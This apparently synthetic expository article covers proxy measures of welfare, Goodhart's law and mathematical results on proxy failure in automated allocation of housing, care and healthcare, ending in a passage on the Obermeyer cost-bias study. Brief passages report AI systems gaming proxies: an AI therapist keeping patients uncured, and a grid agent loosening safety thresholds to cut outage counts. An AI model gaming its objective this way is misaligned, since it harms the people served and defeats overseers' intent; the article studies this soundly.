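# Proxy objectives for human welfare and the unintended social effects of automated allocation

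## Proxies, welfare and automated allocation

An automated allocation system is software that helps officials decide who receives something scarce, such as a place in a care programme, a donor organ, a social home, a cash payment or a weekly visit from a volunteer. The hospitals, councils and charities that run such systems mostly want them to improve people's *welfare*, or wellbeing, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Designers cannot measure welfare directly, so they pick something they can count, such as hospital admissions or points on a questionnaire, and build the system to raise or lower that number. The number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the *true goal*, which is whatever the designers or the public care about.

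A proxy can serve well for years, but it can also improve while people's lives do not, or while some other good suffers. For example, a programme that lowers scores on a loneliness scale might also weaken ties between neighbours, which the scale does not measure. Economists and psychologists have written about this problem since the 1970s, and computer scientists have taken it up more recently.

### The steps of an allocation system

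In an invented example, a council has 100 empty flats and 1,000 applicants, and it buys a system to help choose among them. The work has six steps.

1. Choose a goal. Councillors agree that the flats should go to the people whose lives they will improve most.
2. Choose a measurable outcome. Nobody can look up an improvement in someone's life, so housing officers settle on a fact already in their files: whether a tenant still holds the tenancy after twelve months.
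3. Collect data. Analysts pull the records of 3,000 past tenants, with their incomes, debts and earlier addresses.
4. Predict. A statistical model fitted to those records gives each applicant a probability of still holding the tenancy a year after moving in.
5. Apply the *allocation rule*, the procedure that turns scores, preferences and capacity into a decision. *Capacity* is the number of places, homes or payments available, here 100. The council's rule is to offer the flats to the 100 applicants with the highest scores.
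6. Observe the results. A year later 95 of the 100 tenants are still in their flats. Under the old system the figure was 80.

The proxy came in at step 2, and every later step kept it. The new system is a success by the council's own measure. But the applicants most likely to keep a tenancy are those with steady wages and no arrears, and many of them would have found a private flat anyway. The applicant who sleeps in a car and owes money to two former landlords scored near the bottom. At step 1, the councillors had in mind the *effect of help*, which is a person's outcome with the flat minus the outcome the same person would have had without it. The length of a tenancy doesn't measure how the tenant would have fared without the flat. Retention can therefore rise from 80 to 95 while the flats do less good, even if all the model's predictions are accurate.

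More data will not reveal the mistake either, because the next round of records will cover another 100 tenants whom the system picked and will not show what happened to the other 900 applicants.

Some allocation systems make no predictions. When a waiting list awards points for overcrowding and medical need, for example, the points themselves are the proxy.

### What welfare is, and how people measure it

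Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience and little suffering. Desire theories hold that it goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied, whether or not satisfying them feels good. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

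A warm, dry flat is a gain on all of these views for someone without one, and much everyday policy does not depend on their differences. The differences do matter for a widower who would rather stay in the damp house where his children grew up. If he would be more cheerful in a new flat, moving is better for him on a theory that equates welfare with pleasant experience, but staying is better on one that equates it with satisfied preferences. An objective list includes both his health and his independence, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

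Psychologists make a related distinction between *hedonic* wellbeing, or how people feel and how satisfied they are, and *eudaimonic* wellbeing, or whether they live with meaning and use their abilities. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), a paper on designing AI systems for wellbeing, points out that the appropriate theory may vary with the setting. A designer who chooses a measure therefore also chooses a theory of wellbeing, often without noticing.

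Four kinds of measure are common. The simplest is a life-satisfaction question, in which researchers ask people to rate their lives as a whole, typically from 0 to 10. It is attractive because respondents decide for themselves what matters, but it doesn't measure how they feel from hour to hour. People also judge their lives against what they have come to expect, so a tenant who has lived with mould for ten years may answer 7 while a newcomer to the same flat may answer 4.

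Clinicians and care services more often use symptom scales, which add up answers about problems such as poor sleep, low mood or, on loneliness scales, a lack of company. These scales are good at detecting distress but measure little about the well-being of people who aren't distressed, because a person can score zero for depression and still have little sense of purpose.

Behavioural records, such as appointments, logins, rent payments and minutes of conversation with a volunteer, are the easiest source to use because the organisation already has them. They arrive daily and nobody has to fill in a form. But they don't show the reason for the behaviour. A tenant who never rings the repairs line may have a flat in good condition, or may have given up on getting repairs done.

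Economists have long treated spending as evidence of preference, since people pay for what they want. This inference is weak for people who cannot pay. Public spending on a person is a similarly flawed measure of need, because it also depends on the person's access to services.

Each of these measures has an *omitted good*, something that matters to the true goal but does not appear in the proxy. Combining several measures shrinks the gap, but designers must then decide how much weight to give each one. Van der Maden and colleagues also point out that wellbeing changes slowly, while software adjusts itself in fast cycles. This tempts designers to choose whichever proxy changes quickly. Van der Maden and colleagues still favour wellbeing as an objective for AI, partly because psychologists have put so much work into defining and measuring it. Their position is reasonable, and it makes the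 choice of measure more important.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and one of his early tasks was to find out whether the public's demand for money followed a predictable pattern (Goodhart, 1997, *Whither Now?*). The work, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable statistical relationship, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971. If the relationship held, interest rates alone could keep money growth in check.

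The equation for broad money failed in 1972 and 1973, when the broad money stock, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform, which had led banks to compete hard for deposits. They offered rates so high that some customers could borrow money and redeposit it at a profit. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, kept working for the time being. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and in almost all of them the worst failure was in the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money.

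Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In its usual wording, the footnote states that a statistical regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" once officials use it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, traces that sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about examinations and audit in universities. *Goodhart's law* now generally means Strathern's version, but the original fits automated allocation better, because a model that predicts who will keep a tenancy is a statistical regularity from past records, and the council is using it for control.

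The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the problem slightly earlier than Goodhart. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that the two saw it independently. Campbell presented a version of his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. *Campbell's law* is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

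Campbell's example of a corrupted indicator came from Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the voting figures, even though officials guarded the vote count far more carefully. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, but almost nothing had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote.

Campbell illustrated damage to the process itself with police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell also described an employment office whose managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service, as the invented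 council's software did with its flats. Campbell took these cases seriously but admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### Proxy failure

Researchers in education, medicine, management and machine learning made similar observations, and each field gave them its own name. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that they share one mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the income. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

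In general, a *regulator* (the colonial government, the council) has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* (the residents, the applicants) according to a proxy for it. When the proxy is imperfect and the system is complex, John and colleagues write, "a pressure emerges that pushes the proxy away from the goal". A system is complex in this sense if there are many ways to raise the proxy that do little or nothing for the goal. The agents need not cheat, or even know about the proxy, because selection alone is enough to create this pressure, as it was with the flats.

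John and colleagues think a regulator can seldom do without proxies and pursue the goal itself. Most goals are not visible in a form that anyone can reward, and nobody can foresee every circumstance in which a proxy might mislead. A regulator must also choose, and choosing consistently among many options requires ranking them, which amounts to giving each a single number. The need to rank is especially acute in allocation. With 1,000 applicants for 100 flats, even a housing officer who distrusts scores has to rank people somehow.

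John and colleagues stress that proxy failure is often partial, and they compare the term with "market failure", which does not mean that a market has stopped working altogether. School grades, for example, have inflated but still carry some information. Where the goal directly causes the proxy, the two may not diverge at all. Competition can also limit the divergence, since a firm whose departments chase useless numbers may go bankrupt. Public services have less of this protection, because a council that gives its flats to the wrong people does not go out of business. It is still uncertain how far the account generalises. John and colleagues describe the claim that more complex systems make divergence more likely as a hypothesis that awaits rigorous testing.

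A stricter definition of proxy failure is more useful for judging an allocation system. Under this definition, a proxy fails when raising it does not advance the true goal or sets it back. A proxy that has become less accurate but still directs help to people who benefit from it has diverged from the goal but has not failed.

Several years earlier, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, had sorted the ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart, building on a list of Garrabrant's. They distinguish four routes:

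- Regressional: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects on its errors, so the top scorers tend to be less good than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy to values so unusual that the relationship seen in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes to raise the proxy and in doing so breaks its link with the goal, as a teacher would by simply altering the marks.
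- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, learn what the measure is and act on it.

Every measure is inexact, so regressional failure is always possible, but it is also the mildest kind. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball coach who picks players by height alone will miss some talent but still end up with a better team than a coach who picks at random. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change abruptly once selection becomes strong. Later mathematical work, including *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), gives conditions under which hard optimisation of a proxy is useless and conditions under which it is harmful.

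### Where the harm falls

Whether someone has been harmed depends on what their situation is compared with, and people disagree about which comparison to use. Who bears the harm is a separate question that is easier to describe.

Automated allocation may harm the people it serves. Suppose a council's system gives a tenant a flat twenty miles from the sister who used to look after her children. She gives up her evening job but keeps the tenancy because she has nowhere else to go, so the council records her as a success.

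An allocation may affect somebody other than the applicant. Before her allocation, the same tenant did her mother's shopping and sat with her on Sundays. Her mother, who applied for nothing and appears in no data set, now spends most weeks alone. A *spillover* is an effect of one person's allocation on another person, and a system that scores applicants one at a time has no place to record it.

The damage can also affect shared goods, such as trust or social mixing. If the council fills one building at a time from the top of its list, households with similar incomes and histories will end up side by side, and the estate may lose its mix even if no tenant has a complaint. If residents come to believe that the scoring is rigged, some will stop applying and others will answer less truthfully. Similarly, the bargain in Campbell's burglar example suited both the burglar and the police, but it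 made the criminal record less accurate for everyone else who relied on it. A follow-up survey of the 100 tenants would detect very little of this damage, so the council would also have to ask the neighbours and the 900 people still waiting.

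## Why maximising an incomplete measure can reduce welfare

The invented council did less good with its flats even though its predictions were accurate and nobody cheated. Mathematical models of proxy failure describe several ways this can happen. A system may move resources away from goods that the measure leaves out, select people whose scores are high partly because of error, or reward a step towards the goal so heavily that it never gets past that step.

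### Omitted goods and a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute is something people care about, and more of it is always better. For the council, the attributes might include how long tenants keep their flats, how near they live to relatives, and how well households on an estate mix. A utility function U turns the list into a single number, the true value of that state.

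Resources are limited, so the model includes a cost function C, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within the budget. Because cost rises with every attribute, a council that has spent its whole budget can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. For example, the borough's housing stock limits how far tenants can live from their relatives.

The designers give the system a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. The rest are omitted goods. The system then changes the world step by step, staying within the budget, until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about how it gets there, so their results hold for any method of optimisation.

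Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted good in that state is at its lower bound. Suppose the process has settled and one omitted good, say nearness to relatives, is still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not include nearness, and spend the freed budget on longer tenancies, which the proxy does include. The proxy would then rise, so the supposed final state did not maximise it. The same argument applies to every omitted good. A shared budget is enough to produce this result, even if the omitted goods and the proxy do not otherwise conflict.

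Even when the omitted goods fall to their lower bounds, the final state may be better than the starting one if those goods matter little or the bounds are high enough. Theorem 2 therefore adds a condition, *compactness*, under which the loss has no limit. Ignoring the lower bounds, compactness requires the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least u to be closed and bounded for every level of value u, however low. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or lead to a state worth less than u.

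Theorem 2 states that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every level u and every omitted good, maximising the proxy eventually brings true value down to u or below when that good's lower bound is low enough. The main half of the proof extends the earlier swap. Compactness guarantees that one of the affordable states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If the lower bound leaves room, the system can lower an omitted good a little from that state and spend the savings on something in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any affordable state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The proxy's maximum scores at least as high as this new state, so a system that reaches it also ends up below u.

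Compactness is plausible where trade-offs get worse the further they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the extra value from a little more of it divided by the extra cost. For example, a housing officer's first visit to a struggling tenant may prevent an eviction, while the tenth does very little. Compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and two technical conditions hold: value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of each attribute keeps rising at some minimum rate.

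Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theory with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the simulated system maximises this proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The researchers repeated the simulation with every other pair of attributes and found a loss of true value each time.

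Suppose each of the four attributes starts at 4 and cannot fall below 0. True value is then 16, and the squares add up to 64, which is below the limit of 100. The system can raise revenue and engagement quality to about 5.8 each without changing diversity or wellbeing, which brings true value to 19.7. The highest possible true value is 20, with 5 of each. But the system can raise the proxy further by cutting diversity and wellbeing to 0, which allows revenue and engagement quality to reach about 7.1 each. The proxy has then risen from 8 to 14.1, while true value has fallen from 16 to 14.1.

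### Where the system starts

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness identifies the right cases. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm, because Theorem 2 predicts harm only if an omitted good can fall far enough, which may not be possible in a particular case. Neth gives an example that satisfies compactness, with two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when each good is about 3.32. Suppose the proxy is x alone. It is highest when y = 0 and 2ˣ = 19, which makes both x and true value about 4.25. Whether maximising the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Someone who starts at (3, 3),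 with a true value of 6, ends up worse off, while someone who starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, ends up slightly better off.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If no state can be worth less than some amount, every affordable state is worth at least that amount, and the set of affordable states is unbounded once the lower bounds are set aside. But a floor on utility does not prevent proxy failure. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that maps all values into the range from 0 to 1 and preserves the order of states. Maximising x still leads to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds. This objection matters particularly for welfare, since it is reasonable to think that there is a limit to how badly a life, or a year in a damp flat, can go.

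Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted good is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, but not that it leaves anyone worse off than before. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It holds if some omitted good is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leads to a worse state than the present one. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only at (3, 3).

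Each condition has a matching measure of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable true value minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the current state minus the true value at the proxy's maximum, so it is negative when maximising the proxy improves on the current state.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True value at the start | 6.00 | 4.00 |
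| True value at the proxy's maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Best attainable true value | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Ideal proxy loss shows how much is worth giving up for better measurement. From either starting point, finding out about y and pursuing the true goal is better than maximising the proxy if it uses up less than 2.40 in the same units. At (3, 3), however, it is better than leaving things alone only if it uses up less than 0.64. Actual proxy loss is the relevant measure for the decision a council usually faces, which is whether to switch the system on at all.

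Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Under Theorem 1, the omitted goods already fall to their minimum, and the condition adds that such a state is worse than the present. Its merit is that people can debate it without any mathematics, by asking whether no gain in the measured goods could make up for the complete loss of some omitted good. Fire safety in the council's flats is clearly such a good, while views from the window are probably not. Neth also shows that Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, whereas compactness depends on the numbers that the utility function assigns.

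These results also apply to proxies that contain no part of the true goal. Neth points out that Theorem 1 does not require anyone to value the attributes in the proxy. If a council cares only about x but pursues y because the two were correlated in past records, maximising y still reduces x to its minimum wherever the two compete for the same budget.

A measure that includes every good can still reduce welfare if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) analyses measures that rise with every attribute but can reach their maximum in a state of very low true value. In a mild example using Neth's budget, a proxy of 8x + y counts both goods but gives x eight times the weight it deserves. Its maximum is at about x = 4.15 and y = 1.15, with a true value of 5.3. That is better than leaving y out, but worse than staying at (3, 3).

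### Selecting on an imperfect score

A system can do this kind of damage only if it can move resources from one good to another. Many allocation systems can't do that and just pick names from a list. They face regressional failure instead, because some of the highest scores are high by mistake.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when scores and true values are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve both separately and together. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages and their correlation is r, the mean true value of a group selected by score is r times the group's mean score. For example, if r is 0.6 and the council takes the top 1% of applicants by score, their mean score is 2.67 but their mean true value is about 1.6.

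| Share selected | Mean score | Mean true value (r = 0.6) | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 0.19 |

In this example, the true values of those selected always fall short of their scores, but stronger selection still always helps. It does, however, make the score less useful for ranking the people selected, as the last column shows. A council that fills 100 flats from 1,000 applicants is choosing the top 10%. Among those 100 people, the correlation between score and true benefit is 0.29, so officials who give the best flat to the highest scorer are relying on a poor guide to who will benefit more.

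All of this assumes that r is positive. If the applicants most likely to keep a tenancy would also manage well without help, the council's score may be negatively correlated with the effect of help. If r were −0.2, the top 10% would benefit about 0.35 standard deviations less than the average applicant, and a stricter cut-off would widen that gap.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by shrinking each score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. This gives the council a realistic forecast. But if all the scores are equally unreliable, they all shrink by the same proportion, so their order stays the same and the same applicants get flats. The order changes only when some applicants' scores are less reliable than others', for example because their files contain little information.

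### Why the largest errors matter most

Assuming that errors follow a bell curve is optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study other distributions. In their model, the measure M equals the goal G plus an error, and stronger optimisation means keeping a smaller share of the candidates, chosen for having the highest M. They find that the outcome depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

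Suppose two candidates both score above a very high threshold, one with a good true value and one with a poor one. The poor candidate needed a larger error to reach the threshold. If errors are normally distributed, the larger the error a candidate needs, the smaller the margin by which they typically exceed it. The poor candidate therefore tends to score lower, and the score still carries some information about true value. If errors are exponentially distributed, the typical margin is the same whatever size of error is needed, so the score carries no such information. If errors follow a power law, where most are small but a few are enormous, the typical margin grows with the error needed, so the poor candidate tends to score higher.

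El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of stricter selection depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. When both are normal, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, selection helps up to a point, after which the average goal stays constant however strict the cut-off becomes. When the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to what it would have been with no selection. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) covers a broad class of such cases. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, ever stronger selection brings the average goal back to that of a random draw.

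An incomplete measure can also be an excellent guide among the highest-scoring candidates when the goal has a heavier tail than the measure's error, so that a few candidates really are exceptional.

These results assume that the size of the error does not depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. In the normal case, letting the two depend on each other changes how fast the goal improves but not the general pattern, as long as the goal varies more than the error. They then construct a heavy-tailed case in which candidates with a low goal tend to have the largest errors. There, stronger selection pushes the goal all the way to its minimum. They distinguish four outcomes:

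| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens as selection on the proxy gets stronger |
|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops being informative among those selected, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls towards its minimum |

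In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when the correlation among top candidates is close to zero and strong when it is negative. When the error is independent and follows a power law and the goal is bounded, the law is therefore strong by their definition but only weak by the later one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for cases where the errors in a measure follow a power law. They calculate that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates may be counterproductive, and that choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure in social policy comes near that figure. But the rule is sensitive to its assumptions. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

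A simulation of a recommender system by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how maximising an incomplete measure might serve users badly. The simulated user has a fixed underlying taste, but each item they see shifts what they currently want. The designers know the taste but underestimate the shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, gave an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best version would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that so simple a model is not compelling evidence about practice, but it does show that a measure can correlate strongly with satisfaction across all the candidates and still lead designers to pick a poor one.

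A council would have difficulty finding out which case it is in. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the error is the gap between the measure and a goal that nobody can write down. The paper is about general-purpose AI, where it considers the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default. A council is in a somewhat better position because it can interview 50 tenants at length and compare their circumstances with their scores. But the errors that matter most are rare by definition, and a sample of 50 will probably contain none of them.

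Some measures have a fixed range, which limits how wrong they can be. A wellbeing score from 0 to 10, for example, cannot be wrong by more than 10 points. Debts, hospital bills and hours of contact have no such cap, so a few extreme records can dominate the top of a list. An applicant with an enormous recorded debt may be in desperate need, or the figure may be a typing error.

### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

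A measure can also fail by rewarding something that is useful only for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a step towards something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, an assistant watching her cannot tell whether she likes vegetables or is looking after her health. If health is the reason, a healthier ice cream would suit her better than more vegetables.

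The main example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε. Leaving takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, which gives a reward of −1 for each step spent there. From there the agent can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to keep moving, and the worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average reward of −1.

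Now suppose the designers give a little credit for reaching the instrumental goal. Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100, and let the proxy reward at that goal be +1, while the true reward is −1. An agent that always moves on averages about 0.19 per step in true reward and 0.21 in proxy reward, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of 1 at every step, but a true reward of −1. Maximising the proxy therefore produces the worst possible result, even though the proxy reward is twenty times as high at the terminal goal as at the instrumental goal.

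Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the three-state world. They describe the proxy as a mixture of true reward and *value*, the future reward that people expect from being in a state. As long as the share of value stays above some fixed minimum, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the best policy under the proxy the worst under the true reward. This happens because the rewarding state is hard to revisit, while the agent can easily stay in a state that leads to it for as long as it likes.

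Means can be mistaken for ends even when designers are careful. In a common method of training AI systems, people compare pairs of short episodes, and software infers a reward from their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each episode, but they also consider what it is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the inferred reward can equal the value of each state, which completely merges means and ends. Something similar could happen if a council trained software on its officers' past decisions. If officers often chose budgeting courses because the courses helped people keep their homes, the software might learn to maximise the number of courses.

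There is less evidence outside the three-state model. In experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment practise resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success might never lengthen the exercise, because a cured patient would stop using the therapist. They acknowledge that a responsible provider would notice and fix this fault, but the provider might then encounter another of the same kind.

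Rewarding software for progress helps it learn faster, and Marklund and colleagues note that researchers in 1999 found a way to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The method essentially adds reward for moving forward and subtracts the same amount for moving back, so standing still or going in circles earns nothing. A housing charity could follow the same principle by paying its contractors for the change in a client's situation rather than for each meeting.

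### What the theorems imply for real programmes

Nearly all these results describe what happens once the proxy has reached its maximum or selection has become extremely strict, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth's example shows how much this matters. A system that starts at (2, 2) can raise x from 2 to 4 without changing y, which increases true value from 4 to 6. Raising x by the final quarter point, to 4.25, requires giving up all of y, which reduces true value to 4.25. Stopping at x = 4 would have kept nearly all of the measured gain and avoided the loss.

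Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy consists of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, and the system wastes nothing it takes from the other attributes, then any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves true value. A proxy consisting of whatever people most lack is therefore a reasonable guide for a while.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a highly capable AI system whose objective depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, unrestricted pursuit of a proxy leads to results well below the best that someone could expect from a policy chosen with no specific knowledge of the environment or of the designers' wishes, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. It needs this much information because nobody knows beforehand which outcomes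 the system will be able to bring about, so the proxy has to rank a vast number of them correctly.

In one hypothetical case, an AI agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its objective includes a count of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the number of outages falls but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

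The same paper proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy containing no more than that amount does better than the baseline at some level of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that some of the equally promising default policies must, with some probability, turn out better than others. The proof keeps the system close to those defaults and uses the proxy to influence the choice among them. It establishes that a suitable level of pressure exists but gives no way to find it.

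The theorem about catastrophe has little direct bearing on a council with 100 flats. In its basic form, it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but a housing officer who has seen ten families do well near their relatives has some reason to expect that an eleventh would too. The software also has few outcomes to choose from, because it can only rank 1,000 people.

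People can optimise a proxy much further than the software does. If councillors publish the retention rate every year and judge managers by it, managers may move officers from matching families with neighbourhoods to chasing rent. Each shift is a small version of the swap in the proof of Theorem 1, and over ten years the shifts can add up. Neth mentions experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which AI systems trained on a simplified reward also improved at first and then got worse. These experiments show that the rise and fall isn't limited to toy examples, but they concern machine learning and can't be used to predict when a housing department's results would start to get worse.

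The models also simplify real programmes by assuming that budgets are fixed, nothing else changes, and no applicant alters their behaviour to get a better score. In practice, outside events can hide a failing proxy, since a rise in loneliness on a council's estates may be due to a closed bus route. Outside factors can also protect people from a failing proxy, because officials rarely have enough control to push every omitted good to its minimum. Laws on overcrowding and fire safety, for example, set lower limits that no housing target can override. In Neth's example, a rule that y may not fall below 2 would raise the true value at the proxy's maximum from 4.25 to 6. Other remedies are to hold omitted goods at their present level, revise the proxy, or stop optimising early, and each requires someone to know the current state of those goods.

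The starting point is the easiest of these conditions to check. A town that has no system for allocating its flats, or that allocates them through favours, resembles the start at (2, 2). Maximising even a crude measure may leave its residents better off. A town where experienced officers already weigh family ties, health and the mix of each estate is closer to (3, 3). These officers supply goods that no data set records, so software that replaces them can raise the measured outcome while those goods disappear.

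## Choosing the outcome that ranks people

The outcome a system predicts strongly affects who gets help, however accurate its predictions are. In the best-documented case, American hospitals looked for their sickest patients by predicting how much each patient's care would cost.

### Spending as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes provide a team of dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores patients by risk. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

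Outside researchers rarely see how commercial software works, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the outcome the software predicted and the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

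The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have almost equal spending. In the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients were nevertheless sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, which is useful support because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

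The two findings are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work even when they have insurance, and mistrust or discrimination may keep Black patients from getting treatment. A patient who can't take an afternoon off to see a specialist costs the insurer less, so she gets a lower score.

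To test how much the outcome mattered, the researchers built three new models from the hospital's data. They kept the method and the inputs the same and changed only what each model predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
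| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

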